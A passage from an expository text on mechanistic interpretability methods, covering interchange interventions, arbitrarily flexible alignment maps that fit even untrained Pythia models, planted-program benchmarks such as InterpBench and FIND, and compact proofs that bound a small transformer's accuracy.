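Nothing in a network is labelled m₂, so the researcher also needs a map from the program's variables to the network's activations. The map might match m₂ to one number in the hidden state, for instance. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of base and source pairs on which the network's output matches the program's. A low score could mean that the program is wrong or that the map matches a variable to the wrong activations.

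A program that waits for the whole list and then sorts it has no running maximum. Suppose a network works this way and stores each number in a separate place until the end. A researcher who believes that the network scans might take the place with the first number for m₂. Swapping that value has these effects:

| Base | Source | Output if the network scans | Output of the sorting network |
|---|---|---|---|
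| [3,1,2] | [9,4,1] | 9 | 9 |
| [3,1,2] | [4,9,1] | 9 | 4 |
| [5,4,1] | [2,3,1] | 3 | 4 |

The sorting network passes the test on the first pair because the source happens to start with its largest number, but the other pairs reveal the mistake. Intervention tests therefore need well-chosen pairs, just as querying needs inputs that distinguish the programs. Matching m₂ to the location that holds the second number also fails, because the first pair then leaves the network with 3, 4 and 2, and it returns 4.

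If the researcher swaps both places at once, however, the sorting network passes every time. With the source [4,9,1], its memory holds 4 and 9 after the swap, and it then reads the 2 and returns 9. This is equivalent to an ordinary run on [4,9,2], which any network that finds the maximum would get right. The two stored numbers determine their maximum, but this network hasn't computed it yet. The test can separate the two programs only if the map assigns the running maximum to just part of the memory.

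Even with a good map, an interchange intervention tests only the variables in the program, not how the network computes each of them. A network could find the larger of two numbers by comparing them or by using the absolute value of their difference, and swapping the result would have the same effect in either case.

### Maps that can fit any program

In real networks, a variable is often spread over many activations, so the map has to change coordinates before the swap. Sutter, Minder and colleagues asked what happens when this change of coordinates can be arbitrarily complex (*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, 2025). Their map φ converts a layer's activations into an equally long list of new numbers, and φ⁻¹ converts them back. Each program variable gets its own block of the new numbers. To swap a variable, they apply φ to the layer's activations in both runs, copy the variable's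 block from the source to the base, apply φ⁻¹ and run the rest of the network.

They find the map with distributed alignment search, a method by Geiger and colleagues. It keeps the network's weights fixed and uses gradient descent to adjust φ so that the outputs after swaps match the program's predictions as closely as possible. The researcher has to choose the program and the size of each block beforehand.

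Sutter and colleagues prove that, under five assumptions, a perfect map exists for every program that solves the task:

- The possible inputs are countable, as sentences are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations can produce each possible output.
- The network has enough room to give every variable its own place, in the right order.
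- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the activations then contain all the information about the input, so a flexible enough map can act as a lookup table. For a given swap, it could compute what the program would return and set the activations so that the network returns the same thing. A perfect score would then show how powerful the map is, but not whether the network scans or sorts.

The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random starting weights almost surely satisfy the one about distinct activations, if we ignore the limited precision of computers. But the theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, not that gradient descent will find it from a limited number of examples.

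### Perfect scores on untrained networks

How well a program appears to match a network can depend on the kind of map used to compare them. In one experiment, the task was to decide whether (x₁ = x₂) has the same truth value as (x₃ = x₄), where each x is a short list of numbers. A natural program works out the two equalities separately and then compares them. With linear maps between this program and a trained three-layer network, the match was good in the earlier layers but much worse in the third. With non-linear maps, it was nearly perfect in every layer. Even on a network with random weights, the most complex map scored over 80 per cent.

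They also used sentences like the earlier one about John and Mary, in which John gives Mary a drink. The program has one variable, which records whether the names follow the pattern ABAB, as here, or ABBA. The program returns B for ABAB and A for ABBA. Replacing the variable's value with the one from an ABBA sentence should therefore change the answer from "Mary" to "John".

Sutter and colleagues tested this program on four Pythia language models, with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million weights. Only the two larger models learn the task. Before any training, when none of the models could do the task, non-linear maps fitted the program perfectly to all four. After training, the fit was worse for the two smaller models. The largest model started to learn the task around step 3,000, but an eight-layer map had scored almost perfectly from the start.

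These results don't follow from the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. The problem may be more serious in practice than the theorem implies, because a map can supply a computation that the network doesn't perform at all.

### Restricting the map

One remedy is to allow only linear maps. For the largest Pythia model, the linear map's score rose during training much as the model's accuracy did, as we would expect if the map were finding something the model had learned. Sutter and colleagues find this intuitively persuasive but say they can't justify it formally. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so the map may have learned part of the task itself. And a linear map will miss a variable that the network stores non-linearly, so the test would reject a correct program. Csordás and colleagues reported this kind of storage in 2024 in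 recurrent networks that store sequences.

Another remedy is to test the map on unfamiliar material. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the non-linear map failed on the new names. A test set with new sentences but familiar names had not revealed this. Researchers could also fit a map on lists of numbers below 50 and test it on larger ones. As a control, they could fit the same type of map to an untrained network. If it scores just as well there, the original score is not evidence about what training produced.

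A map's complexity could also count against it. Researchers faced the same choice with probes, small models trained to read a variable from a network's activations. Sutter and colleagues list several approaches from that work, including measuring how accuracy rises with complexity and using description length. For a program fitted to a network, one could total the bits needed to describe the map, the program and its exceptions. But probing researchers never settled on a best approach, and Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case.

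A simple map doesn't guarantee a unique answer either. The many matches that Méloux and colleagues found in their XOR network involved no change of coordinates.

### Networks with a known program inside

The correct program for an ordinary trained network is unknown, so it is hard to know how often these tests give the wrong result. Researchers can measure the error rate on networks made to implement a known program, such as those that Tracr compiles from RASP.

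*InterpBench* (2024) provides 86 networks with known circuits. Its developers made 85 of them by training transformers to behave like Tracr networks under interchange interventions, so that swapping a head or feed-forward layer has the same effect as swapping the corresponding part of the Tracr network. The other network has six layers of four heads and contains a simplified version of the circuit that earlier researchers had proposed for the John and Mary sentences in GPT-2.

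Planted programs show how much weight to give a test that eliminates rival explanations of other networks, though they don't eliminate any themselves. Suppose an intervention test accepts the right program in 80 of 85 planted networks and a plausible wrong one in 17 of the 85. Passing the test would then multiply the odds in favour of a program, relative to such a rival, by about 4.7. That is useful but not decisive, since a rival with ten times the prior probability would still be more probable.

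For methods that use only inputs and outputs, planting a program means hiding a function. *FIND* (2023) is a benchmark of such hidden functions. An automated interpreter chooses inputs, such as country names, observes the outputs and writes a description of the function. The benchmark compares that description with others or uses it to predict the function's behaviour. Its developers concluded that methods based only on the language models of the time were unlikely to automate even high-level interpretability reliably.

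That conclusion is now three years old, and language models have become much better at writing code and running experiments. Newer results on hidden functions are mixed. Chan and Cotterell write that Wei and colleagues reported limited success in 2025 for language-model agents on CodeARC. The later gain of up to 22 percentage points came from a separate algorithm that chose the queries and weighed the candidates. So the difficulty seems to include deciding what to ask and which answer to trust, as well as writing the program.

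Planted programs are probably easier to recover than learned ones, because a compiled network stores its variables separately, while ordinary training tends to mix them. The *InterpBench* networks are trained by gradient descent, so their weights should look more natural, but their training still ties each step of the program to particular heads and layers. The ordinary networks that Huang and colleagues trained could implement the same program in several ways.

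A planted program can also be written concisely in an existing language, which may not be true of the arithmetic heuristics in language models. A method that fails on planted programs is unlikely to be reliable elsewhere, but success on them may not carry over to learned programs.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) uses an explanation of how a network works to prove a lower bound on its accuracy. The proof applies to the network itself, not just to a program extracted from it. The networks are one-layer transformers, without feed-forward layers, that find the largest of a few numbers.

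Suppose such a network reads four numbers from 0 to 63, so it has 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. We could prove its exact accuracy by running it on all of them, without understanding how it works. With twenty numbers, there would be about 10³⁶ inputs, which is too many to run.

Now suppose the explanation is that a single head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it. In a simplified version of such a network, we can check this directly from the weights. Say that a number's attention score is always at least 3 higher than the score of any smaller number. The softmax then gives the largest number, including any repeats of it, a share of the attention of at least

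1 / (1 + 3e⁻³) ≈ 0.87

because at most three numbers compete with it. Next, we check what the head copies. Suppose that full attention to the largest number would put the right answer at least 10 points ahead of every other, and that full attention to some smaller number would put it at most 12 points behind. In the worst case, the right answer still leads by

0.87 × 10 − 0.13 × 12 ≈ 7.1

so the network is right on every list. For this proof, we need to examine only 64 attention scores and a table of 64 × 64 effects on the answers, and neither gets bigger if the lists get longer.

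The bound may be lower than the true accuracy. If the check fails when the largest number is 63, the proof has to count every list containing a 63 as wrong. These lists make up 6.1 per cent of the total, so the guaranteed accuracy falls to 93.9 per cent, even if the network gets them all right.

A wrong explanation can't produce a false guarantee, because the proof checks each step against the weights. If we claimed that the head always attends to the first number, the check on attention would fail for most lists and the bound would be close to zero. Gross and colleagues therefore suggest grading an explanation's faithfulness by how tight the bound is. The length of the proof also matters, as description length does, because trying every input gives the tightest possible bound and explains nothing. A better explanation should give a tighter bound with a shorter proof.

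The proof doesn't always separate good explanations, since two of them could both give tight bounds. It also concerns accuracy rather than fidelity, so for a network that often makes mistakes, it gives little information about where the network goes wrong. The same approach could in principle bound how often the network agrees with a program that makes similar mistakes.

Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that understanding a network shortens the proof, but they could do little to shorten the part about what the head copies. The main obstacle was small, unstructured errors. The explanation matches the real weights only approximately, and the proof has to hold even if every deviation is in the wrong direction. A hundred deviations of 0.1 could add up to 10 in the worst case, although with random signs they would typically add up to about 1. Gross and colleagues suggest that future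 work might settle for guarantees about the typical case. They also say that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights into the networks.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that the method can evaluate any mechanistic explanation, however it was found, so it could grade a synthesised program. They cite later uses by Wu and colleagues in 2024 and Jaburi and colleagues in 2025. They also say that a bound is generally worthless unless the explanation describes a mechanism. Chan and Cotterell's 2026 guarantee is weaker, because it is statistical and holds only if the search has found the right class of programs. But it requires no access to the weights and no understanding of the network, so it could apply to deterministic systems far too large for a compact proof.
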